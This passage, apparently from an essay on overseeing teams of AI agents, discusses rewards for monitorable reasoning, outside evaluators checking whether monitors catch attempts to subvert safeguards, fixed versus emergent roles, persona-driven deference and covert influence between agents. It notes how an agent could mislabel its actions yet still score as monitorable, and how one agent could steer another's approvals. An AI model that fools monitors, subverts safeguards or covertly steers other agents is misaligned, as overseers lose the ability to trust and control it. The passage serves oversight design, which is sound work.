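There is evidence that training can also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for reasoning that has high mutual information with the model's own output. The reward needs no labels or monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular reader. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons.

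A similar reward for roles would encourage agents to state roles that predict their actions. But mutual information doesn't depend on which word goes with which action. If an agent always wrote "paying" before it checked an invoice and "checking" before it paid one, it would score as well as an agent that used the words correctly. The manager would still need people to compare the words with the actions, and would need to keep at least one role reading out of training.

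Most of the Astra figures come from OpenAI's own tests, so outside checks matter. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will examine whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind attempts to subvert safeguards. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

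### Fixing the roles or letting them emerge

The manager could avoid much of this work by assigning the roles. If only agent 3 may approve payments, a simple program can detect an approval by any other agent without clustering or probes. The manager can also give each agent only the credentials its role requires, and will know where to look when something goes wrong.

A fixed arrangement makes it harder for the team to adapt. If a major supplier fails, most of the work may suddenly be finding replacements, leaving the agents assigned to pay invoices with little to do. In July, one agent restored a shared file when its sole owner stopped responding. A strictly enforced one-writer rule would have prevented that repair. Self-organised teams have also produced better work than centrally coordinated ones in some tests, though this may be because their agents could see finished work.

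*Role theory*, a framework in social psychology, treats a social role, such as teacher or parent, as a set of expectations that guides how people behave and how others treat them. People who expect last week's leader to lead again make it harder for anyone else to take over. Language models learned from human writing, so an assigned persona may bring similar expectations. An agent with the title "senior controller" might start giving orders without being instructed to, and its teammates might follow them even when the orders are wrong. Testing the agent alone would not reveal this deference, because it would have no teammates.

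The evidence that labels affect how agents behave in language-model teams is mixed. The titles "Leader" and "Follower" did little by themselves to help agents divide their work, but agents in El Kandoussi's group chats behaved differently when they saw one another's real model names. Neither experiment measured deference, which a manager could test by sending the same mistaken instruction under several titles and counting how many agents follow it under each.

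A reasonable compromise is to fix permissions for risky actions and let the agents divide the rest of the work themselves. The manager would decide which agents may approve payments or use credentials, but not who researches suppliers or drafts orders. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, a single prohibition accounted for most of the separation between the agents' tasks, so a few concrete restrictions may achieve more than detailed personas. A plain description such as "may approve payments up to £500" is also less likely to create unintended expectations than "senior controller".

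Permissions limit what an agent can do, but not how much it influences other agents. If agent 3 approves whatever agent 7 recommends, agent 7 in effect decides which payments go out, although it has no permission to approve any. The manager can detect this by giving agent 3 test invoices with agent 7's recommendations reversed and checking whether agent 3's decisions change.
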